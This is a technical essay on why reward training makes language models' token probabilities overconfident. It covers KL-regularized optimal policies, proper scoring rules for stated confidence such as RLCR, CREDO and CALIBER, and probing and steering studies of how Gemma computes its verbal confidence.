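Suppose an assistant thinks that answer A is 80% likely to be right and answer B 20% likely. If it can give only one answer, it helps the user most by saying A every time, rather than 80% of the time. Its token probability for A will then be near 1, which looks overconfident even though the assistant is answering as helpfully as it can.

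Readers discussing OpenAI's GPT-4 charts online in 2023 used this argument to explain why calibration got worse, and *Express Your Doubts* later made a similar one about answer frequencies. This reasoning suggests an *action-value reading* of tuned models, where the action value of an output is the reward expected from giving it. On this reading, tuning turns a model's probabilities from predictions about text into indications of how valuable each answer is to give.

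### Rewarding right answers does not reward calibration

Others in the same discussions objected that the best answer to a plain yes/no question is the true one, so a good reward should depend only on whether the answer is right. On this view, if the model's probability of saying yes still differs from its probability that the answer is yes, the reward must be flawed.

A small calculation shows where this goes astray. Let q be the probability that the assistant says A, and let it earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward is

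0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

The expected reward is 0.68 at q = 0.8 and 0.80 at q = 1. Although the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, its expected value rises with q until the assistant always says A.

The objection works if the training uses a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the assistant's expected score is 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q), which is highest at exactly q = 0.8. If RLHF amounted to such a rule on factual questions, and the training data were varied enough, the two probabilities would coincide. But a logarithmic score depends on q itself, whereas a reward model sees only the text that the assistant happened to write. It can't tell an A that had probability 0.8 from an A that had probability 1. (A stated confidence is part of the text, so a reward can depend on it.)

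### What the KL penalty changes

With this reward and nothing else, training would push the likelier answer to probability 1 on every question, however slight its lead. The KL penalty in RLHF prevents this. For one prompt, training maximizes

Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. The best policy has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

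Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Training can't change β log Z, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) gives the same solution for single tokens, with each token's value in place of the reward.

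A tuned probability is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on reward. Suppose the reward model scores "Washington" and "George Washington" equally, and the starting model gives the short form three times the probability of the long one. The tuned model will keep this three-to-one ratio, although the two answers are equally valuable. The action-value reading is therefore too simple, because a tuned log-probability depends on both reward and the starting model's prediction.

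To isolate the reward, we have to compare the two models:

β · [log π*(y) − log π_ref(y)] = r(y) − β log Z.

Even this gives the reward only up to a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. We can therefore calculate how much more reward one answer earns than another to the same question, but we can't make the comparisons across questions that calibration requires.

*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) interprets the same relation probabilistically, treating an output's reward as β times the log-probability that the output succeeds. The best policy is then the starting model's distribution conditioned on success, a posterior with the starting model as its prior. A tuned probability can therefore still be a prediction of what the starting model would have written, given that its reply succeeded. The formula fits both readings, so it can't by itself establish that tuned models now choose outputs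 instead of predicting them.

### A worked example with two answers

An invented case shows how much overconfidence the formula produces. Take a group of questions that a network can't tell apart, each with two possible answers, A and B. A is right in a share p of them, and the starting model gives A the probability p, so its token probability equals its credence. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Saying A therefore earns p on average and saying B earns 1 − p, and the formula becomes

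logit(tuned) = logit(p) + (2p − 1)/β

where logit(p) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). With β = 1/3, the results are:

| Credence | Tuned probability | After dividing the log-odds by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.91 |

A single temperature nearly undoes the change, much as a temperature of 2.5 did for Anthropic's RLHF policies. The two cases match because β was set to 1/3. For credences near one half, logit(p) is about 2(2p − 1), so the reward adds roughly logit(p)/(2β), which multiplies the log-odds by about 2.5 at this β. At a credence of 0.95 the factor is only 1.9, so a temperature of 2.5 overcorrects there. The example shows that reward training could produce the pattern Anthropic found, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's training worked this way.

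The correction is perfect in a slightly different version of the example. A standard reward model learns scores from comparisons, and the logistic function of r(A) − r(B) gives the share of raters who prefer A. If the reward model can't distinguish the questions either, and raters always prefer the right answer, it will learn a difference of logit(p). The tuned log-odds are then (1 + 1/β) · logit(p), and dividing them by 1 + 1/β restores every credence. A temperature of 2.5 would correspond to β = 2/3.

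In both versions the tuned model still prefers the same answer, so the accuracy of its most probable answer doesn't change. A higher credence still means a higher tuned probability, so AUROC doesn't change either. This fits GPT-4, whose base and RLHF versions did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions.

At a very small β, such as 1/20, a credence of 0.6 becomes 0.988 and a credence of 0.8 becomes more than 0.99999. Someone who can read the token probabilities can still rank the two answers, but someone who draws ten samples will usually see the same answer ten times in both cases.

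With four options, the errors are less symmetrical. Suppose the model's credences are 0.7 for one option and 0.1 for each of the others, again with β = 1/3 and a reward of 1 for the right option. The tuned probabilities are about 0.93 and 0.02. The top option's probability is now 23 percentage points too high, while each of the others is only 8 points too low, because three options share the loss. In OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 after post-training, calibration is similarly much worse between 60% and 90% than between 10% and 40%. Sharpening would explain this without a separate cause for the larger errors at high probabilities.

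### From whole answers to single tokens

A model chooses an answer one token at a time, and most tokens earn no reward of their own. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out what the optimum means for single tokens. They treat the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. The reward model's score arrives only with the last token, but the KL penalty applies at every token. The optimal value of a token, Q*, adds up everything still to come, and the policy follows from it:

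π*(token) = exp((Q* − V*)/β)

where V* is the value of the text so far, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. So β times the log-probability of a token is its value minus the value of the state.

Q* here includes β log π_ref, the starting model's log-probability for the token. Part of a token's value is therefore how likely the starting model was to write it, so the trained model's probabilities still depend partly on the starting model's predictions, and this result doesn't prove the action-value reading.

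Q* also differs from an ordinary expected reward. Suppose a token leads to a reply worth 1 or a reply worth 0, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. The average reward is 0.5, but the formula with β = 1/3 gives about 0.79 (leaving out the penalty for the token itself) because the tuned model will favor the better reply. The probability of an early token such as "George" therefore depends partly on how well the model can continue from it.

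Rafailov and colleagues also prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, every language model's scores are the optimal values for *some* reward function. This includes base models, which were never trained on a reward. We therefore can't tell from the form of the equation whether a model predicts or pursues value. The action-value reading is testable only if we specify the reward in advance, such as 1 for a right answer. Otherwise we could always find a reward that fits the model's probabilities.

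*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) shows that a token's score under an optimal policy and the token's optimal value differ from their respective averages by the same amount. The paper uses this result to train a separate model whose scores serve as token-level rewards for the language model. This works because the separate model's training is designed to make its scores reflect values. An ordinary chatbot's scores also reflect grammar, style and everything else the model learned from text.

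Some evidence suggests that the difference between tuned and starting log-probabilities tracks what the reward favors. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed a correct summary to say the offer was 250,000 for a management position, then computed the difference for every token. The difference stood out for the false salary and the false position, while the other tokens kept similar values. The model had learned which parts mattered even though raters had compared only whole summaries. But this is a qualitative example in which the model could check the summary against the post, so it doesn't show whether the difference would also reveal a misremembered fact.

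Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether more probable summaries were better. They used beam search, which looks for likely text by keeping several candidates at each step instead of one. With five candidates, the summaries' win rate against human-preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and won less often, which they see as a sign of over-optimizing the reward. If they are right, the tuned probabilities followed what training had rewarded even where it no longer matched quality. But beam search can also improve text from models without reward training, so the initial gain is only modest evidence for the action-value reading.

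Tuning can even lower the probability of a good response. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before applying DPO. Averaged over text from that starting model, π_ref, the change in log-probability under the tuned model, π, is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. The preferred responses then lose probability on average, although their lead over the rejected ones grows. Their drop in probability is therefore not evidence that they lost value relative to the rejected responses.

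### When tuning changes the ranking

Tian and colleagues report that RLHF generally made Llama 2 70B's log-probabilities worse on AUC as well as on expected calibration error (ECE). Sharpening alone would not explain the worse AUC, because sharpening the probabilities of a fixed set of answers does not change their AUC.

Their AUC depends on both accuracy and how well confidence ranks the answers. If confidence carried no information, the AUC would equal the accuracy, so a model whose accuracy fell from 70% to 65% would lose five points of AUC without ranking its answers any worse. The result shows that RLHF did more to Llama 2 than sharpen its probabilities, but it could have worsened the answers, the ranking or both.

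The action-value reading is consistent with either kind of damage if rewards depend on more than truth. In the two-answer example, if the reward model gives answer A an extra point on some questions because raters like how it sounds, a credence of 0.6 in A becomes 0.98 on those questions instead of 0.73. That is higher than the 0.96 for a credence of 0.8 on a question without the extra point, so the less credible answer ranks first, and no temperature can reverse that ranking. A credence of 0.4 in A becomes 0.88, so the model favors an answer it originally rated as probably wrong, and its accuracy falls.

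But this flexibility makes the explanation weaker, because a reward with components other than truth could be consistent with almost any result. If the reward were for truth alone, training should leave the ranking intact, so the AUC result counts against that simple version. The result neither supports nor refutes the broader version.

In Tian and colleagues' tests of gpt-3.5-turbo, temperature scaling left much of the miscalibration in place. It lowered the ECE of the label probability from 0.256 to 0.180 on SciQ and from 0.451 to 0.317 on TruthfulQA. It barely changed the ECE of P(True), which they also estimated by sampling, from 0.312 to 0.309 on SciQ and from 0.470 to 0.471 on TruthfulQA.

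This doesn't necessarily contradict sharpening, because sampled frequencies can't test it fairly. If all ten samples agree, the frequency is 1, and it stays at 1 at any temperature. A strongly sharpened model would produce many such cases. Taking 20 samples instead didn't meaningfully improve gpt-3.5-turbo's calibration, as we would also expect if its probabilities were very close to 0 or 1.

Training for reward can also sharpen P(True), because "True" is an output like any other.

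### Format

Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised that their RLHF policies looked miscalibrated, since reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions toward the behavior that earns the most reward. But their experiments with base models show that changing the prompt can also affect calibration. When a base model judged its own answers with no examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability it assigned to an answer being true, was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding solved examples mainly improved calibration and changed AUROC less. Miscalibration is therefore not a sure sign of reward training.

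Training for reward can also change the format of a model's replies. If "probably A" gets more reward than a bare "A", the bare answer loses probability even when the model is no less confident in A. This can hide overconfidence in the answer probabilities or make them underconfident. The change in format may also have contributed to Llama 2's lower AUC, if it affected some questions more than others.

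Format is a weaker explanation for overconfidence on lettered options, because in He and colleagues' Quora experiment, training on the letter made the model overconfident but training on only the opening bracket did not.

### Overfitting in supervised tuning

The Quora experiment used no reward, so reward can't be the only cause of overconfidence. Supervised fine-tuning may also cause it through overfitting, because the model trains on a limited set of examples, often several times. Suppose the model gives a correct training answer a probability of 0.7. Raising this to 0.99 cuts the loss on that example from 0.36 to 0.01, so training favors the increase even though the correct answer was already the most likely. The higher probability is justified if the model has memorized the example. But if the model also becomes nearly certain of its answers to new questions, where it can't rely on memory,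 it will be overconfident.

This would explain why Zhu and colleagues found more damage from narrow data and why extra passes undid an early gain in calibration. It also makes starting and tuned models harder to compare. The π_ref in the RLHF formula is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which may already be overconfident. Reward training would then sharpen probabilities that no longer matched the base model's, and a temperature fitted afterward would correct for both stages.

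Training several copies of the same supervised model with the same reward but different values of β could help separate the causes. By the formula, the shift in log-odds should be proportional to 1/β, while overconfidence left over from supervised fine-tuning would be the same in every copy. The 1/β prediction applies only to policies close to the optimum, and a real training run may stop well before reaching it.

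### Rewards that have little to do with truth

Raters may prefer answers that are long, agreeable or confident in tone. A reward model that learns these preferences can raise the probability of a wrong answer, as the extra point did in the example. Unlike sharpening, this can damage accuracy and ranking, and improving the language model's knowledge wouldn't prevent it.

Overconfidence can also arise without such preferences. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3-8B became more overconfident on competition problems after training with a reward for correct answers alone. The action-value reading predicts this result, and human raters' preferences are unlikely to explain it. Those preferences could still contribute to overconfidence in ordinary RLHF.

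Training on human preferences might also teach a model the particular errors people make in judging probabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #4: Introducing GPT-4*, suggested that RLHF had replaced GPT-4's good calibration with the miscalibration natural to people. He compared the calibration chart to how people sort chances into a few rough categories, such as "highly unlikely" and "probably". He predicted that other familiar biases would grow too, such as judging a story more likely when someone adds plausible details.

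Mowshowitz expected GPT-4 to bet too much on unlikely events and too little on likely ones, which would make its probabilities too moderate, whereas sharpening makes them too extreme. In most multiple-choice tests, the tuned models gave their preferred answers probabilities that were too high, which favors sharpening. Human biases could still affect what a model says when it describes a probability in words instead of choosing between answers.

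## Which rewards make a stated probability accurate?

The same policy writes both the answer "George Washington" and the stated confidence "80%", and training changes the probability of both in the same way. So if the answer's token probability partly reflects reward, the probability of writing "80%" does too. This is a serious objection to the idea that token probabilities reflect value while stated confidence reflects what the model takes to be true.

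The objection is correct about the probability of writing "80%", but the stated confidence is still 0.8, even if the policy writes it with probability 0.999. An answer such as "George Washington" doesn't contain a probability, so if training raises the probability of writing it from 0.8 to 0.999, the text doesn't preserve the 0.8.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, designed a training loss that makes this separation explicit. The model answers a question and then writes a percentage. Let w_i be the probability it gives to writing the number i, from 0 to 100, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

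Σ w_i · (z − i/100)²

which is the average squared error of a number drawn from the model's distribution. If the answer has a two-in-three chance of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on 67. Training should therefore sharpen the probability of writing "67" all the way to 1, and the number will still be accurate.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.480 to 0.041, and its average ECE over five question sets fell from 0.277 to 0.108. Qwen2.5-7B's average fell only from 0.378 to 0.287, so a loss with the right optimum doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

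### The best number to state under four rewards

Whether the number is accurate depends on the reward. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, given everything the model can tell about it, and let q be the confidence it states. If the reward is the negative squared error, −(q − z)², its expected value is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the best number to state is p. This is the Brier score used as a reward.

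Suppose the reward also includes a bonus bq for sounding sure. Setting the derivative −2(q − p) + b to zero gives q = p + b/2, so with p = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the reward is highest at q = 0.9. A small bonus therefore makes the model overconfident but mostly preserves the ranking of its answers. A larger bonus also damages the ranking, because q can't exceed 1. With b = 0.4, the model maximizes its reward by stating 100% for every answer with a chance of 0.8 or more. Such a bonus is realistic, since reward models tend to score responses higher when they state high confidence, and Sahoo deliberately rewarded words such as "definitely".

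Sahoo also suggests a penalty to protect calibration, equal to the absolute gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. The proposal concerns the probability of the chosen option, but the arithmetic is the same for a stated number. The expected reward is

−p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)q − p

which is a straight line in q, so the best choice is always at one end of the scale. At p = 0.8, stating 0.8 earns −0.32 and stating 1 earns −0.20. The penalty would encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent.

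| Reward | Best q | Best q when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | p | 0.8 |
| Squared error plus bonus bq | p + b/2, up to 1 | 0.9 if b = 0.2 |
| Absolute error | 1 if p is above 0.5, 0 if below | 1 |
| Correctness of the answer only | any | any |

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proves that its method, DCPO, gives accurate confidence under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, which uses squared error. But DCPO's actual reward uses absolute error. The problem with absolute error is smaller here because the target mixes whether the answer was right with how often the model's attempts at the same question succeed. With an equal mixture and p = 0.8, the target is about 0.9 after a right answer and 0.4 after a wrong one, so the best confidence to state is the more common target, 0.9, rather than 0.8.

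Later results fit this analysis. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO on programming problems and measured its stated confidence on four test sets. The model's ECE and Brier score differed by 0.001 on each set. The two measures are equal when a model states only 0% or 100%, so most of its stated confidences were probably close to those extremes.

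### Rewarding the answer and the number together

A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on q, so any change in stated confidence must come from chance or from side effects of training the rest of the response. Calibration can therefore vary widely between runs. Over three runs by Fan and colleagues on programming problems with a correctness reward, the ECE of stated confidence had a standard deviation of 0.070, compared with 0.005 when the reward included a Brier term.

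Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced that combined reward, which they call RLCR:

z − (q − z)².

With the Brier term alone, a model could get the maximum reward by giving an absurd answer and stating 0%. Adding the correctness term z prevents this. When the model states q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

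The logarithmic score is also proper, but it could still give a certainly wrong answer a higher reward than one that might be right. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would earn about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a scoring rule with bounded penalties.

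The base model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one, and a third with neither. The last column of the table gives the average ECE over six other question sets.

| Training and signal | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
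| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

After the model was trained for correctness alone, its stated confidence was no better than claiming 100% every time, which would also give an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The answer's token probability was just as overconfident, but it separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than any other signal in the table. So in this model the stated confidence was the signal that no longer tracked correctness, the reverse of what the dissociation would predict. RLCR corrected the stated confidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

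The improvement came mostly from the reward rather than from analyzing uncertainty. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis. On unfamiliar questions, however, the RLCR model remained overconfident and sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

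*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B, which was already tuned, on five sets of mathematics problems. After further training for correctness, the AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token-based confidence and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. ECE fell for both signals as accuracy rose, but stated confidence had the higher ECE before and after the training.

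The same paper disputes that RLCR preserves accuracy. On the 2024 AIME problems, RLCR scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for the correctness reward. The paper attributes the lower score to a conflict between accuracy and calibration in an overconfident model, where making right answers more likely also raises average confidence. Its derivation ignores that higher accuracy also narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence, so it doesn't show that the goals must conflict. Even so, Damani and colleagues' proof covers only the best possible policy, which a real training run may not reach.

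DCPO avoids the supposed conflict by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the stated probability. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's combined reward but also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Numbers the model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so the model's habits before training matter. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, analyze stating a confidence as choosing one action from a list of numbers. If π_i is the probability of stating number i and u_i is its expected reward, the training pressure on that number's score is

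π_i · (u_i − average reward).

A number that the model writes once in a thousand responses therefore gets very little pressure, even if it would earn the most.

This is a practical problem because models rarely state low confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each mathematics problem from three open models, and fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Training one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

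The KL penalty in ordinary RLHF would preserve these habits even in the optimal policy, because that policy is the starting policy reweighted by reward. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the starting model outputs 95% nine times in ten and 60% otherwise. With a penalty weight of β = 1/3, the best policy under the Brier reward still outputs 95% about 86% of the time. Damani et al. and Fan et al. both left out the penalty.

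Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and score each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then replace the confidence stated in each response with the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that are right. They select equal numbers of responses for each confidence value so that the training data covers the whole scale. The model is trained on the stated confidence in every selected response, but on the reasoning only in the correct ones. Wang and colleagues report that adding CalibSFT improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods across 16 benchmarks, with comparable accuracy.

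### Confidence before and after reasoning

A proper scoring rule makes the stated probability q match p, the chance that the model is right, but p depends on whether the model has an answer when it states q. Before the model starts reasoning, p is how often it solves this question, and once it has an answer, p is the chance that this answer is right.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a model to state two probabilities. The reward for the first depends on how close it is to the share of the model's attempts that succeed. The reward for the second depends on how close it is to 1 if the answer is right, or to 0 if it is wrong. Both rewards use squared error. They tested models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and used the second probability to measure calibration.

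On held-out mathematics problems, the 7B model trained with CALIBER had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.092 and 0.753 for the researchers' version of RLCR. Training for correctness alone lowered the AUROC from 0.644 to 0.502. The researchers used these same problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, so the results on other question sets are a fairer test. On TriviaQA, the ECE was 0.082 for CALIBER, 0.161 for RLCR and 0.317 for the correctness reward.

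Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. On the mathematics problems, this made little difference to the 7B model, whose ECE was 0.024 after the swap. On the other three question sets, the swap raised ECE for both model sizes, including from 0.111 to 0.256 for the 30B model on TriviaQA. A proper reward can therefore still train a model to state the probability of something slightly different from what a user has in mind.

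### When the confidence is in the prose

Most replies don't end with a percentage, and *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward for whole paragraphs, based on how well they help a reader predict answers. For example, the model might write that it is fairly sure of one diagnosis but that two others are possible. A reader then assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer.

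The logarithmic score here measures the accuracy of the reader's forecast of the truth, so the model can't increase its reward by giving an answer that is wrong by its own estimate.

Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs on each topic from Llama 2 7B and used another language model to summarize them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared in the paragraphs. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on these summaries and applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model was about as accurate as versions fine-tuned for factual accuracy and significantly better calibrated. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies.

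This definition of calibration depends on the reader. If a reader takes "I am certain" to mean 80%, then "I am certain" is the best phrase for a claim with an 80% chance of being true. Because words have no fixed probability, training can make them accurate only for readers who interpret them as the reader used in training did.

### Reading confidence from two tokens

The methods so far all put the confidence into words or numbers. Fan and colleagues instead put it into a token probability. Their method, CREDO, adds two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After its answer, the model writes a short analysis of what might be wrong and then reaches a slot for one of the two tokens. Its confidence is

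c = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)].

If the two token probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence c is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, whichever token the model writes. This measure resembles P(True), but Fan and colleagues train it alongside the reinforcement learning. A reward for correctness improves the answers, while a separate loss, the squared difference between c and a target, directly adjusts the two token probabilities. Fan and colleagues also give more weight to answers whose outcome was far from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes.

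Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics and programming, with three runs for each method. The table gives ECE first and AUROC second. The first three rows use the model's stated probability.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 0.199 / 0.775 | 0.182 / 0.753 |
| RLCR | 0.159 / 0.831 | 0.075 / 0.815 |
| DCPO | 0.217 / 0.848 | 0.153 / 0.776 |
| CREDO | 0.103 / 0.933 | 0.064 / 0.850 |

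CREDO also had the highest accuracy, 75.2% on mathematics and 60.0% on programming. Its calibration held up fairly well on the subject it wasn't trained on. The version trained on programming had an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics, and the version trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.138 on programming. A token probability can therefore be a good measure of confidence after reinforcement learning if the model is trained to use it as one.

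Like DCPO's target, CREDO's mixes the result of one response with the success rate of all eight attempts at the question, so it differs from the chance that the answer is right. Suppose the model solves a question half the time, but correctly estimates that this particular solution has a 90% chance of being right. With CREDO's settings, the best stated confidence, c, is then 0.725 rather than 0.9. The mixture makes the training signal less noisy, but pulls confidence towards the average for the question.

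### The channel or the training signal?

CREDO changes both where the confidence appears and how it is trained. To separate the effects of these changes, Fan and colleagues tested other combinations once each. One version used the probability-weighted average of the numbers the model might write and trained it with the same direct loss. Another kept the two tokens but trained them only through reward. A third trained the model for correctness alone and added a separate output layer that learned to predict whether each answer was right. The table gives each version's ECE alongside RLCR's from the matching run.

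| Confidence from | Trained by | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | Direct loss | 0.094 | 0.052 |
| Two tokens | Reward only | 0.262 | 0.187 |
| Average number | Direct loss | 0.251 | 0.180 |
| Written number | RLCR reward | 0.167 | 0.070 |
| Separate output layer | Direct loss | 0.106 | 0.125 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they use the same two tokens. Without the direct loss, the token probabilities were less well calibrated than RLCR's written numbers. We should expect this from the argument about action values, since a reward that depends on which token the model writes drives c to 0 or 1. A reward that depends only on c is the same whichever token the model writes, so it doesn't train the model to prefer either one.

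In a related test on mathematics, Fan and colleagues switched off the direct loss. ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.241, but AUROC fell only from 0.933 to 0.880. The probabilities of the two tokens still separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, but they matched the actual rate of correct answers much less closely.

How confidence is read from the model also matters. Fan and colleagues trained models to write numbers, then averaged over the digits the models might have written, without further training. For the correctness-trained model on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864, while ECE barely changed (0.199 and 0.192). The probabilities of the numbers the model didn't write therefore contained information about whether the answer was right. Writing a single number discards that information, especially when the model uses only a few values.

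These results are evidence against attributing the dissociation simply to the difference between words and probabilities. Training for correctness can make stated confidence useless, and a direct loss can make a token probability accurate. The answer's own probability is especially hard to keep accurate because rewarding answers sharpens it. Stated confidence isn't under this pressure, but that alone doesn't make it accurate.

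### Why ordinary RLHF left some stated confidence usable

GPT-4's stated confidence was very well calibrated on TriviaQA in 2023, although standard RLHF includes no scoring rule for it. OpenAI may have trained the model to state accurate confidence in a way the company hasn't described.

Ordinary human feedback may also act as a rough scoring rule. Raters who can check an answer may prefer confidence when it is right and hesitation when it is wrong. If they also generally like confidence, the reward resembles a squared-error penalty plus a bonus for confidence, and the model will state probabilities that are somewhat too high but still rise with the chance of being right. This requires raters to recognize mistakes, so it should work better for easy facts than for expert questions.

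The simplest explanation is that RLHF mostly left the stated number unchanged. Few training prompts ask for a confidence, so the reward has little direct influence on it, and the KL penalty discourages large changes. A large base model may already have learned a connection between its chance of being right and the words people use for confidence. GPT-3 needed only 50 examples to state useful confidences about its arithmetic. Instruction tuning could then let a model do this without examples.

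If this explanation is right, results should vary with the base model, since RLHF preserves a connection it didn't create. Stated probabilities should also become less accurate when an ordinary reward is applied to them, as happened to Llama3-8B in Leng and colleagues' control run.

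## How does a model produce the confidence it states?

Suppose a model answers "George Washington" and then states 90% confidence. The 90% might come from the same signal that made "George Washington" the most likely answer, in which case it would roughly reflect the token probability. Or the model might assess the answer separately, using other information as well.

Neuroscientists draw a similar distinction for people and animals. On a *first-order* account, confidence comes from the same evidence as the decision. On a *second-order* account, it comes from an evaluation of the decision that draws on partly different evidence. Noticing a mistake right after making it requires second-order confidence, because the evidence behind the decision still favors the mistake.

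If a model's stated confidence were only a report of its token probability, any distortion RLHF causes in that probability would also appear in the stated confidence. A separate assessment could avoid that distortion, but it wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

### Reading and changing activations

At every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called *activations*, which feed into the computation at later layers and later tokens. *Probing* means fitting a simple statistical model that predicts something, such as stated confidence, from the activations. *Steering* means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. *Patching* means copying activations from one run into another to see whether the second run then shows the first run's behavior. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information,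 whereas steering and patching can show that it affects the output.

### Confidence just after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used all three methods in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, a tuned Google model with 62 layers. They collected its answers to TriviaQA questions. In a second prompt, they showed Gemma each question with its answer and asked for its confidence as one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma got 77% of the questions right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12.

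This prompt gives the answer, a line break, the instructions for stating a confidence, and a colon, after which Gemma writes its phrase. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the later instructions. If those activations already contain a confidence that affects the phrase, Gemma must have computed it before reading the request. Alternatively, Gemma may work out its confidence only at the final colon, by going back to the question and answer.

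For the steering test, the researchers took the average activations for 25 answers that Gemma had called "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it had called "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected confidence rather than accuracy. Adding this difference at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the information moves from the line break to the colon.

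In the patching test, replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions lowered Gemma's stated confidence to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, but restoring them at the next token recovered none.

The line break seems to store a confidence, not just the answer's content. When Kumaran and colleagues moved its activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such directional effect.

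They also traced the route by preventing one token from using another's activations. With a shorter prompt and a scale from 0 to 9, cutting the final colon off from the line break changed about 21% of the stated numbers. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. The model therefore doesn't seem to assess the answer from scratch at the colon. But nearly 80% of the numbers stayed the same without the direct link to the line break, so there must be other routes, or enough information must remain without that link. With the full ten-phrase prompt, cutting this link had no effect, possibly because the information could also travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between.

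The results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and, with one exception, Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. The exception was that replacing Magistral's activations at the line break with an average did not disrupt its stated confidence. Probes found the same information spread through its written reasoning, which could have served as a backup.

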